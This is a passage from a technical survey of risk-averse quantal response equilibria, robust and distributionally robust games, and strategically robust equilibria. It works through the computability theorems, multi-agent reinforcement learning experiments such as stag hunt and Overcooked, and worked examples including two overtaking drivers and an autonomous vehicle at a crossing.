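In an RQE, every player's strategy maximises this expression given the others' strategies. The parameter $\tau_i$ measures player $i$'s risk aversion. When it is close to 0, the adversary can hardly change anything and the RQE is nearly a QRE. When it is very large, the adversary is almost unconstrained and the player moves towards the security strategy, apart from the noise. If $\varepsilon_i = 0$, the noise disappears and only risk aversion remains.

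An RQE always exists. Subtracting a convex noise penalty keeps the criterion concave in the player's own probabilities, so Kakutani's theorem applies as it did for drivers who maximise CVaR. Mazumdar and colleagues assume that $D_i$ is continuous in both arguments.

To add CVaR at level $\alpha = 0.5$ to the noisy drivers, let the adversary double the probability that the other car overtakes. The equation becomes

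$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{15 - 130q}{10},$$

and $q \approx 0.215$.

| Drivers | $q$ | Average payoff | Both overtake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.231 | 3.85 | 5.3% |
| Noise only, $\varepsilon = 10$ | 0.336 | 1.03 | 11.3% |
| CVaR only, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.115 | 5.29 | 1.3% |
| Noise and CVaR | 0.215 | 4.15 | 4.6% |

Noise makes the drivers overtake more and risk aversion makes them overtake less, and at these values the two effects nearly cancel. Someone who observed only this game could hardly tell noisy, risk-averse drivers from drivers who play the Nash equilibrium.

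Both models have asymmetric equilibria as well as symmetric ones. With noise alone, one car overtakes 79% of the time and the other 3%, or the reverse. With noise and CVaR, the figures are 80% and 0.7%. These asymmetric equilibria are noisy versions of the two pure Nash equilibria, so neither model determines which car goes first.

### Why the combination is computable

Computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, meaning that no problem in the class PPAD is harder. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that this also holds for approximate equilibria if the permitted error shrinks as an inverse power of the number of actions. For a small constant error, a faster algorithm exists, but it takes more than polynomial time, and Aviad Rubinstein proved that, under suitable assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

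Learning rules can quickly find a weaker kind of equilibrium. A rule has no regret if, over many rounds, its average loss ends up no higher than that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. When all players use such rules, the frequencies of play approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over joint actions from which no player would gain by committing in advance to a fixed action. But a game can have very many of these equilibria, they may correlate players' actions in ways that require coordination, and some put weight on strictly dominated actions. *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (2023) weakens Nash equilibrium differently, by comparing a player's strategy only with alternatives that spread their probability over many actions. According to Mazumdar and colleagues, fast methods exist for approximate versions, but they know of none that lets players learn independently.

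Mazumdar and colleagues obtain their result by treating the imagined adversaries as players. With two original players there are then four. In terms of losses, which each player wants to keep low, player 1 and adversary 1 have

$$L_1 = -u_1(\sigma_1, P_1) - \tfrac{1}{\tau_1} D_1(P_1, \sigma_2) + \varepsilon_1 \nu_1(\sigma_1),$$
$$\bar L_1 = u_1(\sigma_1, P_1) + \tfrac{1}{\tau_1} D_1(P_1, \sigma_2) - \xi_1 \nu_2(\sigma_2).$$

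Player 2 and adversary 2 have the same losses with the indices exchanged. The last term of $\bar L_1$ does not depend on $P_1$, so it does not affect adversary 1's choice. The term makes $\bar L_1$ concave in $\sigma_2$, and $\xi_1$ is the smallest number that achieves this. The original players' strategies in any Nash equilibrium of the four-player game form an RQE of the original game.

The proof then runs as follows.

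1. Let all four players use no-regret rules, which leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium. Let $\hat z$ be the set of average strategies in it.
2. No player would gain by committing to a fixed strategy against the others' varying play. Each loss is concave in the other players' strategies (for $L_1$ this requires $D_1$ to be jointly convex), so a fixed strategy loses at least as much against the others' averages as against their varying play. Each player's average loss in the learning process is therefore no higher than the loss from any fixed strategy against the averages, including the player's own average strategy.
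3. Add the losses of a player and the matching adversary. The payoffs and the penalty $D_1$ cancel, which leaves $L_1 + \bar L_1 = \varepsilon_1 \nu_1(\sigma_1) - \xi_1 \nu_2(\sigma_2)$.
4. Give the first pair a weight $w$ and the second pair $1-w$. The weighted total is
$$\big(w\varepsilon_1 - (1-w)\xi_2\big)\nu_1(\sigma_1) + \big((1-w)\varepsilon_2 - w\xi_1\big)\nu_2(\sigma_2).$$
Some $w$ makes both coefficients non-negative exactly when $\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2 \ge \xi_1\xi_2$.
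5. The total is then convex, so it is no higher at $\hat z$ than on average during learning. By step 2, no single player's loss is lower at $\hat z$ than on average. Both can hold only if all the losses are equal, and then step 2 says that no player can improve on $\hat z$. It is a Nash equilibrium, and its strategies for the original players are an RQE.

The payoffs do not appear in the condition $\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2 \ge \xi_1\xi_2$ because they cancelled in step 3. The $\xi$ terms depend only on the form of the penalties and on how risk-averse the players are.

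One pairing from the appendix keeps the logit response and uses the reverse relative entropy as the adversary's cost, $D(P, \sigma) = \sum_a \sigma(a) \log(\sigma(a)/P(a))$. As a function of $\sigma$, the curved part of $D/\tau - \xi\nu$ is $(1/\tau - \xi)\sum_a \sigma(a)\log\sigma(a)$, which is concave when $\xi \ge 1/\tau$. The smallest $\xi$ that works is therefore $1/\tau$, and the condition becomes $\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2 \ge 1/(\tau_1\tau_2)$, so more risk-averse players need less noise. The same condition applies to the entropic risk measure if the noise penalty is $-\sum_a \log \sigma(a)$, but not if the noise is logit, because no finite $\xi$ then works for strategies that give some action a probability near 0.

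The CVaR drivers with logit noise do not meet the condition either. The adversary's penalty under CVaR is 0 inside a set and infinite outside it, so it is not continuous and no finite $\xi$ exists. The theorem's conclusion also fails for them. If the two cars spend half the time at each of the two lopsided equilibria, their play is a coarse correlated equilibrium in which each car overtakes about 41% of the time on average. The best response to a car that overtakes that often is to overtake 2% of the time, so the averages are not an RQE.

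With the reverse relative entropy, temperature 10 and $\tau = 0.1$, the drivers meet the condition exactly. If a driver overtakes with probability $q$, the adversary raises the other car's probability from $q$ to a number $r$ that satisfies

$$r - q = \tau\,(5 + 65q)\, r(1-r), \qquad \log\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{15 - 65r}{10}.$$

The solution is $q \approx 0.14$ and $r \approx 0.50$. These drivers act as if the other car overtook half the time, and each gets 5.09 on average. This is the only RQE, so the lopsided equilibria no longer exist.

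Neither risk aversion nor noise gives such a guarantee alone. As risk aversion disappears, $1/\tau$ goes to infinity, and no amount of noise satisfies the condition for all games. Enough noise makes any particular game easy, but how much depends on the payoffs. In the two-car game, the lopsided equilibria disappear when the temperature passes about 15, and if all payoffs were ten times as large, the threshold would be about 150. Without noise, the left side of the condition is 0, so the condition fails. Risk aversion can even remove the property that makes a game easy. In a two-player zero-sum game from Mazumdar and colleagues, players with entropic risk measures no longer have opposite interests, because some changes in player 1's strategy make both better off by their own criteria.

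With more than two players, player $i$'s noise must be at least the sum of the $\xi$ terms from all the other players' adversaries. Ten identical players with the logit pairing therefore need $\varepsilon \ge 9/\tau$, compared with $\varepsilon \ge 1/\tau$ for two. Within the parameter range allowed for two players, Mazumdar and colleagues found parameters that reproduce average human play in 13 laboratory games.

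### Games played over many states

Markov games extend matrix games to situations that change over time. In each state, the players choose actions simultaneously, receive rewards that depend on the state and the actions, and move to a new state at random. Mazumdar and colleagues consider games with a fixed number $H$ of steps, in which players apply one risk measure to their opponents' choices and another to the random moves between states.

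The method works backwards. At the last step, each state is a matrix game with its rewards as payoffs, and the algorithm computes an RQE for it. The values of these equilibria then enter the payoffs one step earlier:

$$\hat Q_{i,h}(s, a) = R_{i,h}(s,a) + \min_{\tilde P}\Big\{\sum_{s'} \tilde P(s')\, \hat V_{i,h+1}(s') + D_{\mathrm{env}}\big(\tilde P, P_h(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $R_{i,h}(s,a)$ is player $i$'s reward at step $h$, $P_h(\cdot \mid s,a)$ gives the true probabilities of the next state, and $\hat V_{i,h+1}$ is the value computed for the following step. A second adversary shifts the probabilities towards bad states. The algorithm solves the matrix game with payoffs $\hat Q$ in every state, then does the same for each earlier step back to the first. If the noise is large enough to meet the condition for the matrix games, the result is a Markov RQE, in which no player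 gains by changing strategy at any one step. That condition doesn't depend on the payoffs, which is particularly useful here because the payoffs of the later games are unknown in advance.

If the players do not know the transition probabilities, they can estimate them from a simulator by drawing $N$ samples of the next state for each state and joint action. The theorem on sample size, as printed, has $N$ on both sides, but its proof contains a usable bound. With $S$ states and $A_i$ actions for player $i$, the most any player can gain by deviating at one step is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

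$$8HL\sqrt{\frac{S}{N}\log\frac{2SH\prod_i A_i}{\delta}},$$

where $L$ limits how fast the penalty $D_{\mathrm{env}}$ changes with its second argument. To keep the gain below $\eta$, $N$ must grow like $H^2L^2S/\eta^2$, and the total number of samples is $N$ times $S\prod_i A_i$. Ten players with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions in every state. The RQE removes one obstacle, the difficulty of solving each matrix game, but the growth of the table with the number of players remains.

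Mazumdar and colleagues tested the method on a small grid with a cliff. Two agents each earn 1 for reaching their own goal and −2 for falling off the cliff, where they stay stuck. Each move goes as intended with probability 0.9, or 0.5 when the agents get in each other's way. With more risk aversion and less noise, the second agent stayed far from the cliff and never set out for its goal. With less risk aversion, it reached its goal, and the first agent waited for the path to clear before starting. The behaviour is plausible and changes with the parameters, but the paper shows only the most likely paths in each setting and does not compare them with those of Nash or QRE agents. The experiment also does not test the sample bound, because the algorithm was given the full description of the grid.

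### Endless games and large state spaces

Backward recursion needs a last step. Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, study two-player games that never end, in which a reward one step later counts only $\gamma$ times as much. Their tool is monotonicity. Put the slopes of all four losses, each with respect to its own player's strategy, into one vector $F(z)$. The game is $\alpha$-strongly monotone if

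$$(z - z')^T\big(F(z) - F(z')\big) \ge \alpha\, \|z - z'\|^2$$

for all pairs of strategy sets $z$ and $z'$. Payoffs again cancel, so only the penalties matter. Zhang and Mazumdar prove that a strictly monotone game has exactly one RQE. If it is strongly monotone, a change of size $\Delta$ in the payoff tables moves the equilibrium by at most $2(\sqrt{A_1} + \sqrt{A_2})\,\Delta/\alpha$. For the logit pairing, their matrix condition works out to $\varepsilon_1 > 1/(4\tau_2)$ and $\varepsilon_2 > 1/(4\tau_1)$, which for identical players is a quarter of the noise that the earlier theorem requires.

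Their algorithm keeps an estimate $Q$ of the long-run payoff for each state and joint action. It repeatedly treats the estimates for each state as a matrix game, computes the RQE, and moves $Q$ part of the way towards the reward plus the discounted RQE value of the next state. This converges to an RQE of the endless game if the update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two estimates closer together. Zhang and Mazumdar prove that it is under strong monotonicity and the further condition

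$$\gamma \le \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + 2L\big(\sqrt{A_1} + \sqrt{A_2}\big)},$$

where $L$ limits the steepness of the penalty $D_i$.

This restricts $\gamma$ severely. Strong monotonicity requires the penalty to be strongly convex, so the penalty is at least $\alpha d^2/2$ for two distributions a distance $d$ apart. Two distributions can be $\sqrt 2$ apart, where the penalty is at least $\alpha$, so its steepness $L$ must be at least $\alpha/\sqrt 2$. With two actions per player, $\gamma$ can then never exceed 0.2, whatever the penalties. Reinforcement learning commonly uses discount factors above 0.9. At 0.2, a reward two steps ahead counts for 4% of its value, so the theorem covers only players who hardly look ahead.

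The theorem also requires the penalty to be a metric that satisfies the triangle inequality, but no strongly convex penalty does. Under strong convexity, the midpoint between two distributions is less than half as far from each of them as they are from each other, so going through the midpoint would be shorter than going directly, which violates the inequality. The gap is easy to repair because the proof needs only a limit on how fast the penalty changes with its second argument. Zhang and Mazumdar report no experiments, and each update uses the true transition probabilities. They suggest policy-gradient methods as a next step, and *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* has since introduced a method that learns a strategy and an estimate of its value together.

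*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) returns to games with a fixed number of steps but allows very many states, even a continuum. It assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features of the state and joint action. Its algorithm estimates the feature weights by regression and adds a bonus to feature combinations that have rarely occurred, so that the players explore them. It then computes an approximate RQE in each state the players visit.

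Their measure of error adds up, over $K$ episodes, the most that any player could have gained by deviating. With high probability the total is at most

$$\tilde O\big(L_{\mathrm{env}}\, B \sqrt{K d^3 H^3}\big) + KH\big(e_{\mathrm{env}} + L_{\mathrm{env}}(e_{\mathrm{pol}} + e_{\mathrm{eq}})\big).$$

Here $B$ is an upper limit on the values, $L_{\mathrm{env}}$ is the sensitivity of the environment's risk measure, and $\tilde O$ omits logarithmic factors. The three $e$ terms are the errors from approximating the two risk measures and the equilibrium. The first part of the bound grows with $\sqrt K$, so its average per episode goes to zero, but the second part adds the same amount in every episode. For logit noise, $B$ is $H(1 + \varepsilon \log A)$, where $A$ is the largest number of actions any player has, so the guarantee is weaker for noisier players. The bound does not depend explicitly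 on the number of states. But the features describe joint actions, and a game without known structure would need one for every combination of state and joint action, so the number of features would again grow with the product of the players' action counts.

Gonzales and colleagues give stability as the main reason to prefer RQE to Nash equilibrium. Suppose two players get 1 each if both choose the first action, $x$ each if both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. A standard rule for selecting among the Nash equilibria picks the first action when $x$ is just below 1 and the second when it is just above, so a tiny error in estimating $x$ can switch both players to the other action. An RQE that depends smoothly on the payoffs avoids this sudden switch.

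They also call the RQE "unique by construction", but their argument shows only that each player has a single best response, and several equilibria can still exist. Two drivers with temperature 10 and an entropic risk measure with $\theta = 0.01$ have one equilibrium in which the first overtakes 77% of the time and the second 3%, and another with the roles swapped. Uniqueness and the stability that goes with it require something like Zhang and Mazumdar's monotonicity condition, which relates one player's noise to the other's risk aversion.

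The experiments compared RQE agents with Nash agents and with QRE agents, which are noisy but not risk-averse. The first task was a stag hunt on a nine-by-nine grid. Two agents who both hunt the stag get 4 each. An agent who hunts a hare gets 2 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. When trained and tested together, agents with little risk aversion learned to hunt the stag and reached a team return near 60, while the most risk-averse agents hunted hares and reached a return near 20.

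The researchers then replaced some of the partner's moves with a fixed action. The hare hunters kept nearly all of their return, while the stag hunters lost much of theirs. But these returns are measured relative to what each team earned with a normal partner, so a stag team could lose 60% of its return and still earn more than a hare team that lost nothing.

The second task was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks in a cramped kitchen must share the work of making and delivering soup. When agents worked with the partner they had trained with, moderate risk aversion reduced performance only slightly, and the Nash agents learned more slowly and did worse than all the others. Gonzales and colleagues attribute the Nash agents' poor results to their switching between equilibria, which disrupts any stable division of labour. When 30% of the partner's moves were replaced, moderately risk-averse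 agents kept 60–80% of their return, while the Nash, QRE and less risk-averse agents kept under 40%.

When agents trained by different methods were paired, the moderately risk-averse agent earned around two to three times as much as its Nash partner. This result is harder to interpret, because in a cooperative task the agent with the higher reward may simply have done more of the rewarded steps. The QRE agents did about as well as the Nash agents in these pairings, which suggests that the advantage comes from risk aversion and not from noise.

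### RQE as a target for artificial agents

Mazumdar and colleagues propose RQE as a foundation for multi-agent learning in place of Nash and coarse correlated equilibria. RQE has the advantage that independent learners can reach it without a mediator, and each agent's strategy makes sense by that agent's own criterion. The Overcooked results also show that caution can help with unfamiliar partners. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that must cooperate with partners they did not train with. In games with quadratic payoffs and an entropic risk measure, it finds that each agent's best response is a normal distribution whose spread grows with its noise parameter. In these games, if the partners' randomness is too great for an agent's degree of risk aversion, every strategy has infinite risk and the agent has no basis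 for choosing.

Some of the objections to other equilibria also apply to RQE. Mazumdar and colleagues fault coarse correlated equilibria for putting weight on strictly dominated actions, but logit players take every action with positive probability. At temperature 10, if an action's payoff were always 5 lower than that of staying, a driver would still choose it 61% as often as staying. This may describe people accurately. For a machine, the designer chooses the noise, and outside training it lowers the agent's payoff with no obvious benefit to the agent.

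The guarantee for every payoff table also has a drawback when payoffs are large. With the logit pairing, the condition for two identical players is $\varepsilon\tau \ge 1$. Multiplying the payoffs by ten has the same effect as dividing the noise by ten and multiplying the risk aversion by ten. The drivers who overtook 14% of the time at $\varepsilon = 10$ and $\tau = 0.1$ would then almost never overtake, because the adversary makes them expect the other car to overtake 80% of the time. When the stakes are high, players in the computable range are therefore either very noisy or close to their security strategies. Nash equilibrium is outside this range, because it requires both the noise and the risk aversion to vanish, so the theorem does not conflict with the hardness of computing it.

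In the stag hunt, the computable equilibrium is poor for both players. With the payoffs above, two identical players with the logit pairing at $\varepsilon = \tau = 1$ have a single RQE, in which each hunts the stag 17% of the time and receives 1.77 on average. This is less than the 2 each would get if both hunted hares, and less than half of what each would get if both hunted the stag.

The average payoff is below 2 for all other values of $\varepsilon$ and $\tau$ that satisfy the condition. Both players cannot choose the stag exactly half the time in equilibrium, because the adversary would make each expect the other to choose it less often than that. The hare would then look better, and each would choose the stag less than half the time. The equilibrium is unique throughout this range and changes continuously with $\varepsilon$ and $\tau$, so because the probability of choosing the stag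 is below one half at one point, it is below one half everywhere. If each player chooses the stag with probability $s$, the average payoff is $2 - 2s(1-2s)$, which is less than 2 for every $s$ between 0 and 1/2.

The two-car game gives the opposite result because the risky action harms the other driver. The cautious RQE yields a payoff of 5.09, compared with 3.85 for the Nash drivers. A designer who wants agents to do well together therefore has to know whether the risky action in their game harms the other players, as overtaking does, or helps them, as hunting the stag does. The condition for computability can't be used to determine this because it ignores the payoffs.

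## Robust equilibria and how they compare with risk aversion

A player with a coherent risk measure, like a player in an RQE, behaves as if an adversary had shifted the odds. Both know the true odds, and the imagined adversary only represents their dislike of bad outcomes. Players in a robust equilibrium are risk-neutral, but they are unsure about the payoffs, the odds or each other's strategies, and they judge a strategy by its lowest expected payoff over everything they consider possible.

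### Unknown payoffs

The standard treatment of unknown payoffs comes from John Harsanyi, whose Bayesian games of the 1960s assume that all players know the probability distribution from which chance draws the payoffs. Aghassi and Bertsimas (2006), in *Robust game theory*, dropped the distribution. Player $i$ knows only that the payoff table $u_i$ belongs to some set $\mathcal{U}_i$, and solves

$$\max_{\sigma_i}\ \min_{u_i \in \mathcal{U}_i}\ \sum_a u_i(a) \prod_j \sigma_j(a_j).$$

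In a robust-optimisation equilibrium, each player's strategy maximises their worst-case expected payoff over the set of possible payoffs, given the others' strategies. Aghassi and Bertsimas prove that such an equilibrium exists whenever the game is finite and the set of possible payoffs is bounded.

Suppose the two drivers know only that overtaking alone has a payoff between 10 and 30 and that a collision has a payoff between −70 and −30. Lower payoffs are worse for every mixed strategy, so the worst case is 10 for overtaking alone and −70 for a collision. If the other driver overtakes with probability $q$, a driver is indifferent between staying and overtaking when $5(1-q) = 10(1-q) - 70q$, which gives $q = 1/15$, about 0.07. The two outcomes in which one car overtakes and the other stays are also equilibria.

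Those two outcomes are also ex post equilibria, meaning that each strategy is a best response whichever table turns out to be true. The mixed equilibrium is not, because the drivers are indifferent under only some of the possible tables. Aghassi and Bertsimas show that every ex post equilibrium is also a robust equilibrium, and that some games have no ex post equilibrium. The heads-or-tails game has none if the row player's prize for matching on heads is some number $v$ between 8 and 10. The row player mixes only if the column player chooses heads with probability $1/(1+v)$, and no single probability is right for every $v$. A robust row player assumes the lowest prize, 8, so the column player chooses heads with probability 1/9.

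Crespi, Radi and Rocca (2017), in *Robust games*, extended the model to a broader class of payoff functions and linked its equilibria to ε-Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain more than ε by switching. To see why they are linked, suppose the set contains the true table, and the worst table lowers a player's expected payoff by at most $d$, whatever everyone plays. The worst-case value of any strategy then lies between its true expected payoff and that payoff minus $d$, so a player who maximises the worst-case value can gain at most $d$ by switching. In the example above, with 20 and −50 as the true payoffs, $d$ is at most 20. A driver at the equilibrium with $q = 1/15$ could gain about 10 by always overtaking.

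### Unknown odds

Players usually know more about the payoffs than their range, but rarely know their exact distribution. *Distributionally Robust Game Theory* (Loizou, 2015), a master's thesis at Imperial College London, models this intermediate case. Players know a set of possible payoff distributions, and each maximises CVaR under the worst distribution in the set. At $\alpha = 1$ the players are indifferent to risk, and only the ambiguity about the distribution remains. If the set also contains just one distribution, the game is a Bayesian game without private information. If it contains every distribution over a set of payoff tables, the worst one puts all its weight on the worst table, and the game is the robust game of Aghassi and Bertsimas.

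The two-car game shows the steps from one model to the next. Let overtaking a car that stays pay 30 on a dry road and 10 on a wet one, with the other payoffs as before:

| What drivers know about the road | Criterion | $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Wet with probability 0.5 | mean | 0.23 |
| Wet with probability 0.3 to 0.7 | worst-case mean | 0.18 |
| Wet with probability 0.3 to 0.7 | worst-case CVaR, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 0.16 |
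| Either wet or dry | worst-case mean | 0.09 |

In the third row, the drivers first assume that the road is wet 70% of the time and then average over the worst 90% of cases, which lowers the prize for overtaking from 16 to 14.4. Combining the two kinds of caution makes the computation harder. Loizou shows that the equilibria solve a system of multilinear equations and inequalities, but Gangwani and Sinha point out that a strategy's value has no convenient closed formula when the extra worst case is added to CVaR.

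For risk-neutral players, Shaojian Qu and three colleagues published a general existence theorem in 2017, and Gangwani and Sinha give a shorter proof. A finite game with an ambiguity set about payoffs has an equilibrium if the expected payoff of every combination of actions stays within fixed bounds across the set. The worst-case payoff is concave in the player's own probabilities because it is the lowest of many linear functions. Kakutani's theorem also requires it to be continuous, which follows from the bounds. The ambiguity set may contain infinitely many distributions, but each affects the worst-case payoff only through a finite list of numbers, the expected payoffs of the combinations of actions. These lists form a bounded set, and the minimum of a continuous function over a closed and bounded set varies continuously.

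### Doubts about the other players

Players in these models are unsure about payoffs and odds but trust the predicted strategies of their opponents. Economists began to relax the assumption of trust in the 1990s. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had given axioms in 1989 for people who maximise the lowest expected utility over a set of distributions. James Dow and Sérgio Werlang in 1994, and Massimo Marinacci in 2000, then defined equilibria for players with vague beliefs about each other's actions. Probabilities that add up to less than 1 can express such a belief, with the missing weight assigned to the worst outcome.

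If a driver gives the prediction $q$ a weight of only $1-c$, the driver acts as if the other car overtook with probability $(1-c)q + c$. Setting this equal to 3/13 gives

$$q = \frac{3/13 - c}{1 - c},$$

which is 0.145 for $c = 0.1$. Once $c$ exceeds 3/13, drivers stay whatever the prediction is.

Sam Ganzfried's "safe equilibrium" (2023) has the same structure. Each player assumes that the opponent is rational with some probability and hostile otherwise, which gives the same formula here. Lanzetti and colleagues object that this model cannot protect players against moves outside the equilibrium. It does protect them in the two-car game, because each driver allows for a chance of at least $c$ that the other car will overtake even if it is supposed to stay.

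### Strategically robust equilibrium

Lanzetti and colleagues give each player an ambiguity set centred on the others' equilibrium strategies. A set of strategies $\bar\sigma$ is a strategically robust equilibrium at level $\varepsilon$ if, for every player $i$,

$$\bar\sigma_i \in \arg\max_{\sigma_i}\ \min_{\tau \in \mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(\bar\sigma_{-i})} U_i(\sigma_i, \tau),$$

where $\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(\bar\sigma_{-i})$ contains every distribution over the others' actions within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $\bar\sigma_{-i}$. The players therefore know what the equilibrium prescribes and allow for a limited departure from it. The set moves with the equilibrium, unlike a set of possible payoffs, which is the same whatever the players do.

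The distance comes from optimal transport, the theory of moving a pile of earth into a new shape as cheaply as possible. One first chooses a distance $d(a,b)$ between any two actions. The distance between distributions $\sigma$ and $\tau$ is then the lowest cost of turning one into the other,

$$W(\sigma, \tau) = \min_\gamma \sum_{a,b} \gamma(a,b)\, d(a,b),$$

where $\gamma(a,b)$ is the probability moved from $a$ to $b$. (A more general version raises the distances to a power.) If all actions are one unit apart, $W$ is the total amount of probability moved, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ allows the opponent to depart from the equilibrium by ten percentage points. The modeller can also treat some departures as more plausible than others. If braking late is one unit from stopping and not braking at all is two units from it, then $\varepsilon = 0.1$ allows a driver who should stop to brake late 10%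 of the time, or not to brake 5% of the time.

Lanzetti and colleagues chose this distance over several alternatives. Relative entropy, the measure behind the entropic criterion, is infinite for any distribution that uses an action outside the equilibrium, so a set based on it cannot include unexpected actions. A set defined by a few averages does not shrink to a single distribution when the modeller removes the ambiguity, so it does not recover Nash equilibrium. With more than two players, they place the set around the joint distribution of everyone else's actions. This protects players against opponents who deviate together and keeps the worst case a linear problem, which it would not be if the opponents could only deviate independently.

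Strategically robust equilibria exist under the same conditions as Nash equilibria, for finite games and for games with closed, bounded sets of actions and continuous payoffs. The key step is showing that the ambiguity set changes continuously as its centre moves. The worst-case payoff is then continuous, and it is also concave, so an extension of Kakutani's theorem applies. The heads-or-tails game has no equilibrium if the row player dislikes variance from all sources, but it has a strategically robust one. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the row player chooses heads with probability 0.6 and the column player with probability 0.2.

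In two-player zero-sum games, where Nash equilibria and security strategies coincide, robustness of this kind has no effect.

### The cost of computing it

A best response to infinitely many possible opponents looks hard to compute, but duality reduces it to a linear program. The player solves

$$\max_{\sigma_i,\ \lambda \ge 0}\ -\lambda\varepsilon + \sum_a \bar\sigma_{-i}(a)\, \min_b \big\{ U_i(\sigma_i, b) + \lambda\, d(a,b) \big\}.$$

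An imaginary adversary may replace the opponents' action $a$ with any other action $b$, at a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of distance between them. In the two-car game, a driver who overtakes with probability $p$ gets $5 + 65p$ less when the other car overtakes than when it stays. The optimal $\lambda$ equals this loss, and the formula becomes the ordinary expected payoff minus $\varepsilon(5+65p)$.

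The optimality conditions of the players' linear programs together form a complementarity problem, a system in which certain pairs of quantities cannot both be positive. For two players the system is linear, as it is for Nash equilibrium, so the same solvers work. Lanzetti and colleagues also prove that finding an approximate equilibrium is in PPAD for any number of players, and is therefore no harder in the worst case than finding a Nash equilibrium. They cannot use the usual proof, which checks only deviations to pure strategies, because a robust player may prefer a mixture to every pure strategy. Instead, they treat $\lambda$ as an extra choice for each player, which gives a game with concave payoffs, and apply a recent result about such games.

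They conjecture that robustness might make the computation easier, because at very large $\varepsilon$ the players use their security strategies, which a linear program can find quickly. The conjecture is open, but a similar result holds for RQE, which are tractable to compute in every game when players are risk-averse and noisy enough.

### Two drivers who doubt each other

Suppose each driver allows for the other's probability of overtaking to be up to $\delta$ higher or lower than the equilibrium value $q$. The other car's overtaking is bad news whatever the driver does, so the worst case is $q + \delta$. A driver who maximises expected payoff at those odds is indifferent when $q + \delta = 3/13$, so the mixed equilibrium is

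$$q = \frac{3}{13} - \delta.$$

| $\delta$ | $q$ | Average payoff | Both overtake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Nash) | 0.231 | 3.85 | 5.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.181 | 4.68 | 3.3% |
| 0.10 | 0.131 | 5.20 | 1.7% |
| 2/13 | 0.077 | 5.38 | 0.6% |
| 3/13 or more | 0 | 5.00 | 0% |

Once $\delta$ reaches 3/13, both cars staying in lane is a robust equilibrium, with a payoff of 5 each. This is not a Nash equilibrium, but a driver who fears that the other will overtake more than 23% of the time does not want to overtake. Above 3/13, it is the only robust equilibrium. One car overtaking while the other stays is no longer an equilibrium, because the driver who is supposed to overtake does not trust the other to stay.

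While the drivers still mix, they must be indifferent at the worst-case odds, so those odds equal the Nash odds of 3/13. Each driver's worst-case payoff is therefore the Nash payoff of 3.85, whatever $\delta$ is. Nobody deviates in equilibrium, so each driver's actual payoff can only be higher than this. The same argument applies to other mixed equilibria in which the worst-case odds equal the Nash odds.

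### A crossing, a workplace, a bridge and a market

Lanzetti and colleagues found higher payoffs for all players in several games, an effect they call "coordination via robustification". Their main example is a family waiting to cross the street as an autonomous vehicle approaches. The vehicle can maintain its speed, decelerate or stop, and the family can wait or cross. If the vehicle maintains its speed and the family crosses, the payoffs are −50 for the vehicle and −100 for the family. The game has three Nash equilibria. In one the vehicle maintains its speed while the family waits, in another the vehicle stops while the family crosses, and the third is mixed. If both sides use their security strategies, the vehicle stops and the family waits.

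As $\varepsilon$ rises, the equilibria change as follows:

| $\varepsilon$ | Strategically robust equilibria |
|---|---|
| below 0.03 | maintain and wait; stop and cross; a mixed one |
| 0.03 to 0.11 | decelerate and wait; stop and cross; a mixed one |
| 0.11 to 0.65 | decelerate and wait |
| 0.66 and above | stop and wait |

Neither Nash equilibrium nor security strategies can produce the outcome in which the vehicle slows down and the family waits. Lanzetti and colleagues consider this outcome the natural solution and suggest that most human drivers would choose it, though they did not test any drivers. They also show that decelerating gives the vehicle a higher average payoff than maintaining speed as soon as 3% of pedestrians cross when they should wait. The first threshold in the table comes from the same calculation, because the worst case at level $\varepsilon$ is a family that crosses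 with probability $\varepsilon$. The vehicle therefore changes its strategy at the value of $\varepsilon$ where slowing down starts to give the higher average payoff.

In the inspection game, a worker can shirk or work and an employer can inspect or not:

| | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Shirk** | 0, −5 | 10, −10 |
| **Work** | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |

In the Nash equilibrium, the worker shirks half the time and the employer inspects half the time, giving the worker an average payoff of 5 and the employer −2.5. A robust worker allows for more inspection than in equilibrium, and a robust employer allows for more shirking, so the probabilities of shirking and inspecting both fall to $1/2 - \varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the worker's payoff is 5.63 and the employer's is 0.63. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the worker always works, the employer never inspects, and each gets 5. When $\varepsilon$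 is slightly above 0.5, the employer always inspects, and the employer's payoff drops from 5 to 0.

The congestion example exhibits Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone slower. Two drivers travel between the same two places by an upper or a lower road. They take 14 units of time each if they choose different roads, and 19 or 20 each if they choose the same one. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver's expected time is 16.7. A bridge between the roads adds two zigzag routes, only one of which is worth using. In the symmetric equilibrium with the bridge, each driver takes the upper road with probability 0.5, the lower road with probability 0.4 and the zigzag route with probability 0.1, and the expected time rises to 17.

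Robustness has the opposite effect. If any two routes are one unit apart, the probability of the zigzag route is $0.1 - \varepsilon$, because that is the route on which each driver least wants to meet the other. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ neither driver uses the bridge, and their expected time returns to 16.7. Lanzetti and colleagues track the equilibrium with the largest total travel time and report that both drivers' times fall in that equilibrium too.

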